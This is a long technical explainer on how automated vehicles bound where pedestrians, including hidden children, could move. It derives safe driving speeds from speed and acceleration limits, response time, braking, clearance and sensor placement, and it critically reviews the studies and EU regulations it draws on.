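If the sensors measure a person at 2.5 m/s with an error of 0.21 m/s, the planner adds the error and a margin of 0.1 m/s to raise the speed bound to 2.81 m/s. It raises the acceleration limit in the same way, with a margin of 0.05 m/s². The margins are meant to keep the person from immediately exceeding the new limits, but they are small. If a child is still speeding up, the bound stays just above their current speed and doesn't allow for how fast they will eventually run.

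### Tests on walking pedestrians

Koschi and colleagues tested the physical part of the method, without the traffic rules, on two datasets. In the first, they predicted the positions of 11 pedestrians for a total of 7,008 s, looking two seconds ahead each time. In the second, they used 389 pedestrians from a street scene in Zurich. In both, every recorded position was inside the predicted set.

The first test included only people who were walking, so it provides little evidence about someone who suddenly runs. It included only 11 people, and none broke the limits. If each person counts as one independent case, that result is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with almost a quarter of similar pedestrians breaking them. The large measurement errors also enlarged the sets, which made the test easier to pass.

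The Zurich test is stronger because a perfect result for 389 people lowers that figure to about 1 in 130. But the 0.6 m/s² limit came from the same Zurich recordings, so the test partly compares the limit with its own source. In earlier work that apparently used the same recordings and limits, Liu and colleagues found that 1.2% of their cases fell outside the predicted sets. Koschi and colleagues also allowed for measurement errors of up to 0.3 m in position and 0.15 m/s in speed, which probably accounts for much of the improvement.

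Koschi and Althoff's road test came closer to including running people. On 13 March 2019 they ran the newer version of the method in a BMW on public roads, driving a 17 km route between Unterschleißheim and Munich four times. They counted how often the planner had to raise a limit. In the 15,650 cases involving pedestrians, it raised the speed bound 5.83% of the time, to as much as 6.78 m/s, and the acceleration limit 6.91% of the time, to as much as 7.41 m/s².

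Koschi and Althoff attribute most of the violations across all types of road user to measurement error or gaps in the car's map of its surroundings, and don't say how many involved a person running. They consider the initial limits reasonable because the raised values were on average only slightly higher. That is hard to accept for pedestrians. When the planner raised their speed bound, it went from 2.0 m/s to an average of 3.39 m/s, and the acceleration limit more than doubled on average, to 2.18 m/s². These increases are large even after subtracting the margins included in the figures. Either some people were moving much faster than assumed or the tracker often made it look as if they were, and the planner has to handle both.

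### Learning the set from recordings

A developer can use recordings of people to estimate what they might do, instead of choosing fixed limits. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* does this with drone recordings of a large junction in Tianjin, China. For each pedestrian the car detects, the software selects recorded stretches of walking that began where the person might now be, headed within 45° of the same direction and had the same behaviour label, such as "cross left" or "cross illegal". At each time step, it finds the average recorded velocity and the largest deviation from it, and assumes that the person's velocity will differ from the average by no more than that. It then uses every simple (linear) model of motion that fits the recordings to compute the set of positions the person could reach.

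For a person on one corner of the junction, a baseline that ignores labels and headings produced sets averaging 652 m², compared with 141 m² for someone crossing to the right and 64 m² for someone crossing straight ahead. But at longer horizons, the smaller sets contained the person's true position only about 91% of the time, compared with about 98% for the baseline.

The computed set provably contains every position the person could reach, assuming that the software has identified the right behaviour, the labels are correct and the recordings include the extremes of what people do. The baseline doesn't depend on identifying the behaviour but still missed about 2% of positions, so at least one of the other two assumptions must have been false.

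Recordings are also scarcest where a planner most needs them. The experiment left out movement slower than 0.5 m/s to remove people who were almost stationary beside the crossings, which also excluded people waiting at the kerb. In one scenario, the area of the set for illegal crossings varied widely, averaging 750 m² with a standard deviation of 2,242 m², probably because the matching recordings were too few or too varied.

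Labelling behaviour by hand takes work and can miss unusual patterns. *Pedestrian Motion Prediction Using Transformer-based Behavior Clustering and Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Fragkedaki, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the hand labels with groups that a neural network helped to find in the same Tianjin data. In one example of illegal crossing, this reduced the set of possible positions from 122 m² to 74 m². Across all the test data, however, the new sets were larger on average (260 m², against 176 m² with hand labels) and contained the true position more often.

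Fragkedaki and colleagues excluded any trial in which one of the methods had no matching recordings or ran out of memory, and removed outliers they considered impractical. They point out that a real vehicle would switch to a different prediction method in the excluded cases. But a person with no match in the recordings is likely to be doing something unusual, such as sprinting across the junction. The accuracy figures therefore don't cover the people for whom a guarantee would be most valuable, and a planner would still need fixed limits for them.

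A guarantee based on behaviour recorded at one junction may also fail at another, where people behave differently. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) develops guarantees that weaken gradually as new behaviour departs from the recorded behaviour, with the difference measured by a standard distance between probability distributions. A developer would still need to estimate that distance for the new junction.

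### Simpler shapes and faster calculations

Many recent systems use simpler methods than the 2018 one. In a driving simulator, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) assumes that a pedestrian can move up to 1 m in any direction every half-second, a speed bound of 2 m/s. *Handling Pedestrian Uncertainty in Coordinating Autonomous Vehicles at Signal-Free Intersections* (2025) draws an ellipse around the person that extends further in front of them than behind and has an adjustable size. An ellipse is easy to build into a vehicle's controller, but unless its size is derived from limits on the person's motion, it isn't guaranteed to contain everywhere they could be two seconds later.

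*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) uses a speed of 2.8 m/s and a circle shifted slightly forward, because turning round takes time. The paper describes this speed as fast walking, although Graubohm and colleagues give the same figure for a running child. The method is meant to identify which pedestrians a car's sensors must not miss. In simulated crash scenarios, 96% of the pedestrians it flagged were labelled critical, but it flagged only 45% of all the pedestrians labelled critical. The labels came from other calculations of risk, so the pedestrians it missed didn't necessarily move outside the circle.

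Computing the set can be harder for vehicles because the planner may not know exactly how another car responds to steering and braking. Das and Ornik speed this up by using only the single model that takes the car furthest, or nearly furthest, in the direction of interest. Their calculation took 0.15 s instead of 0.46 s, but its answer was up to 4.8% shorter than the full calculation's, so a planner that needs a guarantee would have to add a margin. For a pedestrian modelled as a point, the reach formula gives the distance in any one direction almost immediately.

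Full set-based prediction is still used as a safety check on newer kinds of planner. *SanDRA* (2025) has a large language model propose driving decisions, then uses the predicted sets of positions of other vehicles to mark where the car must not go. It also forecasts their most likely movements, but only to help the car follow traffic rules while interacting with those vehicles.

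## Turning the bound into a driving speed

To choose a speed, the planner needs one number from the reachable set: the shortest time in which the person could get to the strip of road the car will sweep. For a point-sized person with speed bound u and lateral gap d, that time is

T = d/u

The person at the kerb is 2 m away and has a speed bound of 2 m/s, so T is one second. The car's safe speed then depends on its response time t and its braking deceleration a.

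### Stopping short or passing first

Suppose the car is travelling at a steady speed v when the person sets off, and the collision point is a distance x ahead of its front bumper. If the car holds its speed, its front covers a distance vT before the person arrives, so it passes first when

x ≤ vT

If it brakes, it stops short of the collision point when

x ≥ v·t + v²/(2a)

If x falls between these two distances, neither option works. At 30 km/h this was the stretch from 8.3 m to 9.5 m in the opening example. The stretch disappears once the stopping distance is no longer than vT. Dividing both by v gives t + v/(2a) ≤ T, so

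permitted speed = 2a(T − t)

At or below this speed, the car has a safe option wherever it is when the person sets off. With a gap of 2 m and a deceleration of 6.5 m/s², the permitted speeds are:

| Speed bound | Time to cover 2 m | Permitted speed, 0.5 s response | Permitted speed, 1 s response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m/s | 1.43 s | 43 km/h | 20 km/h |
| 1.6 m/s | 1.25 s | 35 km/h | 12 km/h |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.00 s | 23 km/h | 0 |
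| 2.8 m/s | 0.71 s | 10 km/h | 0 |
| 4.0 m/s or more | 0.50 s or less | 0 | 0 |

A result of zero means the person could arrive before or just as the brakes take effect. The car then has to move over, or stop well back and wait.

Raising the bound from an adult's walk (1.6 m/s) to a young child's run (2.8 m/s) cuts the permitted speed by 71%, from 35 to 10 km/h. The speed falls so steeply because the response time t takes up a fixed amount of T, and only the remainder counts towards the speed. When T is barely longer than t, a slightly shorter T or longer t removes most of that remainder.

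Traffic engineers met the same problem at traffic lights. Improbable Research's *The Dilemma-Zone Calculation* (2014) describes a 1960 paper by Gazis, Herman and Maradudin, of General Motors, about drivers who can neither stop nor get through when a badly timed light turns amber. The usual remedy is a longer amber. The University of Idaho's *The Theoretical Basis of the Yellow and Red Clearance Intervals*, a teaching text, calculates that drivers travelling at 35 mph (56 km/h) who react in one second and brake at 3 m/s² need 3.6 s of amber. The formula is t + v/(2a), the same equation solved for time. Unlike a signal engineer, the planner can't change the time available, so it has to choose a speed to fit.

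The guarantee also requires the car to choose correctly between braking and holding its speed. Suppose a car is travelling at 23 km/h, the speed permitted for a bound of 2 m/s, and is 6 m from the collision point when the person sets off. If it holds its speed, it passes in 0.92 s, just ahead of them. If it brakes as hard as it can, it gets there after 1.1 s and hits them at 9 km/h. An emergency braking system that brakes for everyone who steps out could therefore cause a collision that the planner had ruled out.

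Passing first also needs a clear road ahead. In a queue, the vehicle in front may brake and block the car, so the planner can't rely on passing first and must choose a lower speed.

### How much each assumption matters

With a deceleration of 6.5 m/s², each tenth of a second added to T or taken off t raises the allowable speed by 4.7 km/h. At a bound of 2 m/s, each extra 10 cm of lateral gap raises it by 2.3 km/h.

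Sensor errors can therefore greatly reduce the permitted speed. Subtracting the smallest position error in Koschi and colleagues' recordings (0.19 m) from the 2 m gap lowers the speed from 23 to 19 km/h, and subtracting the largest (0.96 m) lowers it to 1 km/h.

The response time has to include part of the time the brakes take to build up. A European Union regulation of August 2022 on fully automated vehicles assumes that a car starts emergency braking after 0.1 s and takes another 0.3 s to reach its full deceleration of 6 m/s². If the braking builds up steadily, the car travels about as far before stopping as it would if the brakes came on fully halfway through the build-up, so the effective response time is 0.25 s. Graubohm and colleagues allow four times as long, partly because a car never slows to a new speed limit instantly.

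The same regulation requires these vehicles to avoid a visible pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h, or 1.4 m/s. With that speed as the bound and the regulation's braking values, the formula permits 51 km/h past someone 2 m away. With the values that Graubohm and colleagues use (1.6 m/s, 1 s and 6.5 m/s²), it permits 12 km/h. Both sets of values look reasonable, but the first permits more than four times the speed of the second.

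Friction has a simpler effect, because the permitted speed is proportional to the deceleration. For a bound of 2 m/s and a half-second response:

| Deceleration | Permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 6.5 m/s² | 23 km/h |
| 4 m/s² (a round figure for a wet road) | 14 km/h |
| 1 m/s² (ice or packed snow) | 4 km/h |

The planner may not have enough information to choose the right row. Graubohm and colleagues note that a vehicle can never fully determine the available friction while driving, because it depends on the weather, the road surface and tyre wear. A planner could assume a lower deceleration whenever the wipers are on or the air is near freezing, although this will slow the car on some roads with plenty of grip. Better tyres and brakes don't help when T is shorter than t.

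### Someone standing and someone already running

Someone standing still needs time to reach top speed. If their top speed is 2.8 m/s and their acceleration is at most 2 m/s², they need at least 1.41 s to cover 2 m. Accounting for this acceleration limit raises the vehicle's permitted speed from 10 to 43 km/h.

Crash investigators also take acceleration into account. *Acceleration and Speeds of Young Pedestrians* (2000) measured people aged 5 to 17 from a standing start, because their acceleration helps determine how much time a driver had when a child standing in full view ran out. Vaughan and Bain, in *Speeds and accelerations of school children*, warn that ignoring acceleration can make estimates of how long someone took to run from the kerb into a car substantially wrong.

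Someone who is already moving towards the road has done some or all of their accelerating. With a top speed of 2.8 m/s, an acceleration limit of 2 m/s² and a gap of 2 m:

| What the person is doing | Time to reach the car's path | Permitted speed, 0.5 s response | Permitted speed, 1 s response |
|---|---|---|---|
| standing | 1.41 s | 43 km/h | 19 km/h |
| walking towards the road at 1.4 m/s | 0.89 s | 18 km/h | 0 |
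| running towards the road at 2.8 m/s | 0.71 s | 10 km/h | 0 |

The planner has to keep measuring how fast each person is moving towards the road. Using the running figure for everyone would make cars crawl past every bus stop, while using the standing figure would allow more than four times the safe speed past a running child.

The 43 km/h figure is optimistic because a person who has just set off has hardly moved. At 2 m/s², they cover 4 cm in the first 0.2 s. A tracker that relies on position alone, with an error of 0.19 m, may need 0.44 s to detect the movement. Adding this delay to the response time cuts the permitted speed to 22 km/h. A tracker that also measures speed, with the smallest speed error in the recordings (0.21 m/s), could detect the movement after about 0.1 s, and the permitted speed would be 38 km/h. A developer who relies on an acceleration limit therefore needs to measure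 how quickly the sensors detect that a person has started moving, as well as how quickly they detect the person.

People running along the pavement have no speed towards the road, so the calculation treats them as if they were standing still. This is safe only if they can't turn more sharply than the acceleration limit allows. Unless the developer has evidence about how sharply runners turn, it is safer to assume that they are already running towards the car.

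### Stricter and looser rules

A stricter rule than stop-or-pass requires the car to have stopped before the person could arrive, wherever the car is when the person sets off. Stopping takes t + v/a, so the maximum permitted speed is a(T − t), half the speed that stop-or-pass allows.

*Autonomes Fahren*, a book on automated driving, considers a car driving 3 m from the kerb when a pedestrian may step out at 1.4 m/s. A human driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 5 m/s² could drive at about 20 km/h. A hypothetical automated car that reacts in half the time and brakes at 7 m/s² could drive at about 40 km/h. The book concludes that where automated vehicles have to go slowly, human drivers should perhaps go even slower. Under stop-or-pass, the two speeds would be about 40 and 80 km/h. Few people would be comfortable with a car passing 3 m from a pedestrian at 80 km/h, even if the calculation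 is correct for someone who never moves faster than a walk.

Under the stricter rule, the car never has to choose between stopping and passing, so hard braking is always a correct response. The person also can't walk into the side of a moving car, because the car has stopped by the time they reach it. But the rule is a form of passive safety, so the car may stop in front of traffic that has no room to avoid it, a drawback Koschi raised.

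A looser rule would accept some collisions as long as they are slow. Call the stop-or-pass speed v₀. When a car is driving faster than v₀, the worst moment for the person to set off is when the car is just too far away to pass first. By the time its brakes take effect, it has a distance of v(T − t) left in which to slow down, and it hits the person at

impact speed = √(v(v − v₀))

For the person at the kerb, with a bound of 2 m/s and a half-second response, v₀ is 23 km/h. A car at 30 km/h could hit them at up to 14 km/h, and a car at 50 km/h at up to 36 km/h. This would happen only if the person set off during a dangerous period lasting (v − v₀)/(2a), which is 0.14 s at 30 km/h and 0.57 s at 50 km/h, about four times as long.

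Solving for v gives the highest speed that keeps the impact below a chosen limit w:

permitted speed = ½(v₀ + √(v₀² + 4w²))

The rules compare as follows, again for a 2 m gap, a half-second response and 6.5 m/s²:

| Speed bound | Stationary in time | Stop or pass | Impact at 10 km/h or less | Impact at 20 km/h or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s | 18 km/h | 35 km/h | 38 km/h | 44 km/h |
| 2.0 m/s | 12 km/h | 23 km/h | 27 km/h | 35 km/h |
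| 2.8 m/s | 5 km/h | 10 km/h | 16 km/h | 26 km/h |
| 4.0 m/s | 0 | 0 | 10 km/h | 20 km/h |

An impact limit makes the driving speed much less sensitive to the bound. As the bound rises from 1.6 to 4.0 m/s, the stop-or-pass speed falls from 35 km/h to zero, while the speed under a 20 km/h impact limit roughly halves. The speed under an impact limit never reaches zero, so the car can keep moving past someone who might sprint. But the developer has to state openly how hard the car may hit a person. An impact speed that would bruise an adult may seriously injure a small child or a frail older person.

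The European Union regulation is looser. It requires a vehicle to slow by at least 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who comes out from behind an obstruction. It sets no maximum impact speed, so a car travelling at 50 km/h may hit the person at 30 km/h. Graubohm and colleagues add that the rule is sometimes physically impossible to meet, because the person may appear at any distance, however short.

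For road users who move into the vehicle's path at short notice, the regulation requires the vehicle to avoid a collision only if at least 0.48 s remains before impact at 10 km/h, or 1.64 s at 60 km/h. These figures fit t + v/(2a) with the regulation's own braking values, so the rule has the same form as the stop-or-pass formula. But the time is measured from when the other road user is already more than 30 cm into the lane, and the rule doesn't require the vehicle to slow down beforehand. As Graubohm and colleagues point out, the threshold rises with the vehicle's speed. A vehicle at 10 km/h has to avoid anyone who enters its lane more than 1.3 m ahead. At 60 km/h that distance is 27 m, so a faster vehicle is excused from more collisions.

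This allowance doesn't apply to parking systems. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires automated valet parking, at no more than 30 km/h, to avoid every collision in the direction of driving. The manufacturer has to specify a safety distance and a matching maximum speed, so it has to choose its own speed bound for people in the car park.

### Moving over and slowing early

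Slowing down is not the only way to satisfy the formula. If the car moves half a metre further from the person at the kerb, T rises from 1 s to 1.25 s and the permitted speed from 23 to 35 km/h. Graubohm and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a larger lateral distance is the most important measure against uncertainties such as hidden areas. With a half-second response and 6.5 m/s², the car can keep its speed if the gap is at least:

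| Speed bound | Gap needed at 30 km/h | Gap needed at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s | 1.8 m | 2.5 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 2.3 m | 3.1 m |
| 2.8 m/s | 3.2 m | 4.4 m |

Many streets don't have this much room. Oncoming traffic may block the move, and on a narrow street with people on both pavements, moving away from one person brings the car closer to another. The best position then gives both people the same T. If one is running and the other is standing, that position is well off centre.

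When the car does have to slow, it doesn't need to hold the lower speed along the whole street. Graubohm and colleagues calculate the highest speed from which the car can still stop in the distance x that remains:

v = √(a²t² + 2ax) − at

This limit falls as the car approaches. For the person at the kerb, it reaches 23 km/h when the car is 6.5 m from the collision point. From there, a car that holds 23 km/h will pass that point before the person can reach it, so the limit no longer applies and the car can speed up.

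A car that drove at 30 km/h until the limit forced it to slow would have to brake at more than 4 m/s², which is uncomfortable and may alarm whoever is following. To brake at a gentle 1.5 m/s², it has to start about 16 m from the collision point, or 57 m if it was travelling at 50 km/h. The plan still relies on braking at 6.5 m/s² if the person steps out. Braking that hard for ordinary slowing would save very little time.

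Even a small reduction in speed can give the car another way to avoid a collision. Koschi and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, simulated a car approaching a pedestrian who had just entered a crossing against a red light at 1.4 m/s. At 13.8 m/s (50 km/h), the car could avoid the pedestrian only by swerving into the lane to its left, which might have been occupied. At 12.5 m/s (45 km/h), it could also do so by emergency braking. With a half-second response and a deceleration of 6.5 m/s², slowing by 5 km/h shortens the stopping distance by 3.3 m. Their planner works out escape manoeuvres for several speeds at once, so that it can find such a reduction before one is needed.

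### Keeping a fail-safe plan ready

The formula assumes one person and a steady approach. On a real street, people change direction and new ones appear, so the planner must recheck its plan several times a second. Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* describes how to do this while keeping an ordinary planner that gives a comfortable ride.

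One planner produces a comfortable path based on what other road users will most likely do. A separate safety layer checks that path against everything they could legally do and finds the last moment at which the car could still get to safety. It keeps the path up to that moment, then adds a fail-safe plan that ends in a safe state, such as standing still in a suitable place. The car may follow only this combined plan.

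On the next cycle, the safety layer tries to build a new combined plan. If it succeeds, the car switches to it and never uses the old escape. If it fails, the car continues with the previous plan, including its escape, which the layer has already found safe. Since the car starts from a standstill and always has a checked plan, it stays safe as long as the assumptions hold. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* presents the same kind of check as a layer that developers can add to existing planners.

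When planning an escape, the safety layer first checks whether braking is enough, because passengers tend to prefer it. If braking isn't enough, the layer tries to swerve into the next lane. Swerving distance grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed, so swerving helps mainly at higher speeds. With Pek and Althoff's values for a full lane change (3.5 m sideways at up to 8 m/s² after a 0.3 s delay), braking at 6.5 m/s² takes less distance than swerving at speeds below about 44 km/h.

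Steering and braking share the tyres' grip. If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total and the car is using 4.8 m/s² to swerve, 6.4 m/s² is left for braking. If a wet road reduces the total to 5 m/s², the same swerve leaves only 1.4 m/s². A planner that treated steering and braking separately could choose an escape that the car can't carry out.

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW. In one test, they replaced the comfortable planner with a deliberately bad one that weaved and chose random speeds. When the BMW drove at a foam car without slowing, the fail-safe plan stopped it in time. In another test, they placed a foam pedestrian at the edge of the lane and simulated its movement into the road at 1.5 m/s, timed so that braking alone would not be enough. The BMW swerved into the next lane at 44 km/h, passed the dummy and stopped. These tests show that a real car can follow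 the plans, but not whether its sensors would detect in time that a real person had started to move.

Pek and Althoff tested how often the safety layer would intervene by running it on recordings of a human driver between Unterschleißheim and Munich. In the drive with the most interventions, it did not approve 101 of 6,157 plans (1.64%). They judged just under half of these interventions justified, mostly because the driver was following another vehicle too closely. Three of the 101 involved a pedestrian who suddenly entered the road. The unjustified interventions came mainly from missing right-of-way rules and numerical failures in the software. The longest of these lasted 1.75 s and would have slowed the car by 30%.

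The low intervention rate depends on the 0.6 m/s² limit on pedestrian acceleration, which the 2018 method also used. Under that limit, someone standing 2 m from the car's path needs 2.6 s to reach it. With Pek and Althoff's 0.3 s response and 4 m/s² braking, the stop-or-pass formula would permit 66 km/h. Raising the pedestrian acceleration limit to 2 m/s² would reduce that to 32 km/h, and the safety layer would presumably have intervened more often on streets with people near the kerb.

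Pek and Althoff start each escape at the last possible moment because designers usually want safety systems to intervene late. So if the comfortable planner doesn't account for the person at the kerb, the car will drive at full speed until the check fails and then brake hard. Using the formula in the comfortable planner to estimate in advance what speed will pass the check can help avoid this. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of methods that keep a second plan ready, lists work on fail-safe planning going back to 2016.

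### Body width, vehicle length and side impacts

The calculation so far treats the person as a point and the car as only a front bumper, but both take up space in two directions. If the sensors measure the 2 m gap from the centre of a person with a radius of 0.35 m, the true gap is 1.65 m. For a person moving at 2 m/s, this lowers the permitted driving speed from 23 to 15 km/h.

The person also takes up about 0.7 m along the road. The car must either stop before it reaches the near side of their body or have its front past the far side when they arrive. Graubohm and colleagues allow for half of this width when they place the collision point. Allowing for all of it reduces the 23 km/h to 16 km/h, even if the 2 m gap is already measured from the edge of the body. Correcting both errors reduces it to 8 km/h.

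The car's length matters if the developer also wants to prevent people from walking into its side while it moves. The rear bumper then has to clear the collision point before the person arrives, which takes longer. Traffic engineers allow for this separately. In the University of Idaho example, all the lights stay red for 1.1 s so that a 20-foot car can clear a 40-foot junction.

For a car of length L, passing completely or stopping short covers every case only if T − t is at least √(2L/a). With a 4.5 m car, a half-second response and a bound of 2 m/s, this requires a gap of about 3.4 m. For anyone closer, the car can protect its sides only by being stationary before they arrive, so the stricter rule applies and the permitted speed at 2 m is 12 km/h. With a larger gap, the permitted speed is

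a(T − t) + √(a²(T − t)² − 2aL)

At a gap of 4 m, this gives 57 km/h instead of the 70 km/h that the simple formula allows. A 12 m bus with the same brakes needs a 4.8 m gap before it can go faster than the stricter rule permits.

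## People who may be hidden from view

Every calculation so far has started from a person's measured position and speed. When a parked van blocks the view, the sensors can't measure either one or detect whether anyone is there. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three collisions involving driverless Waymo cars in 2023 and 2024 in which a large vehicle blocked the view. In one, in San Francisco, the car struck a cyclist who had been behind a delivery truck.

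Of everything the planner doesn't know about a hidden person, their speed restricts the car most. In the earlier example, the car could travel at 43 km/h past someone standing 2 m from its path, but had to slow to 10 km/h for someone already running at 2.8 m/s. A hidden person may have been running before they came into view, so the planner has to use the lower speed. Accelerating at 2 m/s², a person reaches 2.8 m/s in about 2 m, which is about the width of a parked van.

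The acceleration limit, which greatly helped to keep the car moving past people standing at the kerb, therefore does not help with people who may be hidden. The tracker is also least reliable when such a person first appears, because it has no earlier measurements of them and needs at least two positions to calculate a speed.

### Placing the phantom pedestrian

To allow for someone hidden from view, the planner puts a phantom pedestrian at the hidden spot closest to the car's path, assumes they are about to run out, and chooses a speed at which the car could still avoid them. Graubohm and colleagues work out this speed for a car passing a motorhome parked at the side of a straight road. The dangerous place is just beyond the far end of the motorhome, where a child could be waiting to cross.

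A line drawn from the car's sensor past the corner of the motorhome separates what the sensor can see from what it can't. Beyond the corner, the line slants away from the road. A whole person can be out of sight only if they stand far enough back for the line to miss both shoulders. For a sensor level with the front bumper, the distance from the car's path to the nearest such spot is

d = c + w(c + y)/s

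where c is the clearance between the car's path and the motorhome, w the width of the person, y the distance of the sensor from the side of the car nearest the motorhome, and s the distance still to go to the collision point. As the car approaches, s shrinks and the line swings round, so the phantom has to move further back. A narrow person can hide closer to the road than a wide one, which is one reason why children are the main concern.

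The phantom matters only while it could get in front of the car. If u is the speed bound and v the speed of the car, that is the case as long as

d/u ≤ s/v

The left side is the time the person needs to reach the car's path, and the right side is the time the car needs to reach the collision point. While the condition holds, the car has to be able to stop in the distance that remains, so its speed must stay below

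v = √(t²a² + 2as) − ta

with response time t and deceleration a, as in the previous section. The table applies Graubohm and colleagues' formulas and values (1.6 m/s, 1 s and 6.5 m/s²) to a clearance of 1 m, a child 25 cm wide, and a car 2.1 m wide with its sensor on the front corner farther from the motorhome.

| Distance to collision point | Speed limit | Car's time to get there at that speed | Nearest hidden spot | Child's time to reach the car's path |
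|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 39 km/h | 1.84 s | 1.04 m | 0.65 s |
| 10 m | 24 km/h | 1.51 s | 1.08 m | 0.67 s |
| 5 m | 14 km/h | 1.30 s | 1.16 m | 0.72 s |
| 2 m | 6 km/h | 1.14 s | 1.39 m | 0.87 s |
| 1 m | 3 km/h | 1.07 s | 1.78 m | 1.11 s |

In the last row, the child would arrive after the front of the car had passed, so the limit no longer applies and the car can speed up. This is possible only because the car's view opens up as it moves forward. If a child could still be hidden 1 m from the car's path, the child could reach it in 0.63 s, well within the one-second response time, and no speed above zero would be safe.

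### How slowly the car has to pass

Graubohm and colleagues calculated the limit for this situation on a road with a posted limit of 50 km/h. The car had to start slowing about 20 m before it drew level with the motorhome, and for a short distance the calculated limit was below 1 m/s, which is slower than walking pace. They used the same 1 m clearance as a test by Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, in which a child dummy comes out from behind a parked vehicle. That test measures whether a car brakes once the dummy appears, but doesn't specify how far it should have slowed beforehand.

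They then simulated a harder case, a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit and three parked motorhomes. Oncoming traffic forced the car to pass the motorhomes with only 0.325 m of clearance.

| Assumptions about hidden people | Travel time | Average speed past the motorhomes | Lowest speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8 s | 30 km/h | none applied |
| Moderate | 29.1 s | 10.3 km/h | 1.7 km/h |
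| Extreme | 76.0 s | 1.9 km/h | 0.023 km/h |

Under the moderate assumptions, each motorhome delayed the car by about four seconds. Under the extreme assumptions, which combined a very slow response, black ice and sprinting pedestrians, the delay was about 20 seconds per motorhome. At the lowest limit under these extreme assumptions, the car would need more than two and a half minutes to move a metre.

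The moderate case is more troubling than the extreme one, because the car slows almost to a standstill and still protects only people who walk. Its assumptions would not hold if a child ran out at 2.8 m/s or rode out on a bicycle, or if the road were icy. Graubohm and colleagues add that children can also jump out of a parked car, which the model does not account for. They describe the braking as extremely uncomfortable and conclude that the behaviour is not a suitable solution.

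They see two options. Cities could remove the hiding places next to the road, or the public could accept that some of these collisions will happen even with automated cars. They argue that developers should not make that decision alone. Each driver now has to defend their own choice of speed after a crash, whereas a developer chooses for a whole fleet. Drivers in Germany may generally trust adults, but not children, to stay on the pavement, yet even careful drivers rarely crawl past parked cars. If developers programmed the same habit into a fleet, they would be making an unwritten compromise explicit.

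Graubohm and colleagues make a strong case for openness about assumptions, since changing them can multiply the travel time by two and a half. Nvidia's *Safety Force Field* also assumes road users in every hidden area, but they found no published values for the assumptions behind it. A public debate would still need data on how often people step out from behind parked vehicles, which their study did not have. Without that data, no one can say how many injuries a given speed limit would prevent.

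In *Design and Retrofitting of Urban Intersections for Safe CAV Deployment*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Stern (2025) found in simulations that removing fixed obstructions to the view could make junctions safer for pedestrians and cyclists. The simulations were too short to show how much each design element contributed.

### Clearance and sensor position

Graubohm and colleagues chose a deliberately difficult case. Motorhomes are tall, the street was narrow and oncoming traffic kept the car from moving over. A wider clearance helps twice, because it gives the person further to go and lets the sensor see further round the corner. With the same sensor, response time, deceleration and 25 cm child, their formulas give these lowest speeds on the way past:

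| Clearance | Speed bound 1.6 m/s | Speed bound 2.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 4 km/h | 1 km/h |
| 2 m | 17 km/h | 3 km/h |
| 3 m | 43 km/h | 10 km/h |

Two extra metres of clearance raise the car's permitted speed about tenfold if a hidden person is assumed to move no faster than walking pace. If the person could be a running child, the car needs 3 m of clearance to reach even 10 km/h.

The sensor's position on the car can determine whether the car gets past a parked vehicle at all. At a clearance of 1 m and with the walking bound, a car with a sensor on the front corner farther from the parked vehicle must slow to 3.6 km/h. If the only sensor is on the nearer front corner, the car must slow to 1.4 km/h because the sensor's view opens later. With a sensor in the middle of the roof, 2 m behind the bumper, a child could still be hidden 1.26 m from the car's path when the bumper reaches the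 collision point. The child could cover that distance in 0.79 s, which is less than the response time, so the limit still applies and the car would have to creep forward ever more slowly without getting past.

Roof sensors have the advantage beside ordinary cars because their view over a low bonnet can show, long before the automated vehicle arrives, that nobody is hidden there. Graubohm and colleagues see their result as a reason to add wide-angle sensors at the front. The concept vehicle in their simulation has a sensor module with a 270° view at each corner.

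The formula optimistically assumes that a person is detected once any part of their body is in view. If detection requires half the body to be in view, the phantom can stand closer to the road undetected. With the sensor on the farther front corner and a 1 m clearance, the lowest speed then falls from 3.6 to 2 km/h. A developer would need to measure how much of the body must be in view by testing the detector on partly hidden children, since its performance on people in full view is little guide to this.

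### Phantoms at every edge of the view

A single parked motorhome on a straight road has one dangerous corner, but at a busy junction buses, walls and other cars can all block the view. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018) place one phantom vehicle on each stretch of the edge of the car's view from which traffic could enter its route. Each phantom represents every position along that stretch, every speed up to a limit and a range of directions, so one calculation covers all the vehicles that could be about to appear. Placing phantoms at thousands of random hidden spots would still leave gaps between them.

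Koschi extended this to pedestrians and cyclists. In each planning cycle, the software:

- finds where the boundary of the sensors' view crosses lanes, cycle paths and places where people walk
- discards the vehicle and cycle crossings from which nobody could affect the car
- puts a phantom at each remaining crossing and predicts its movement together with that of the visible road users

A phantom pedestrian can start anywhere along its section of the boundary, moving in any direction at any speed from zero to 2 m/s. Because it may already be at top speed, its reachable set grows by 2 m in the first second, while that of a visible person standing still grows by half a metre.

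The 2018 method's traffic rules complicate this, because the planner assumes that a person on the pavement will stay off the road until measurements show that they could not stop at the kerb. No measurement could show this for a phantom, which might always be standing still. If a developer applies the same rule to phantoms, the prediction may never include the child behind the motorhome entering the road. The software also places phantom pedestrians only where the map allows people to walk. To cover a child between two parked vans, a developer would have to mark the parking lane as walkable and switch off the rule that keeps pedestrians out of the road.

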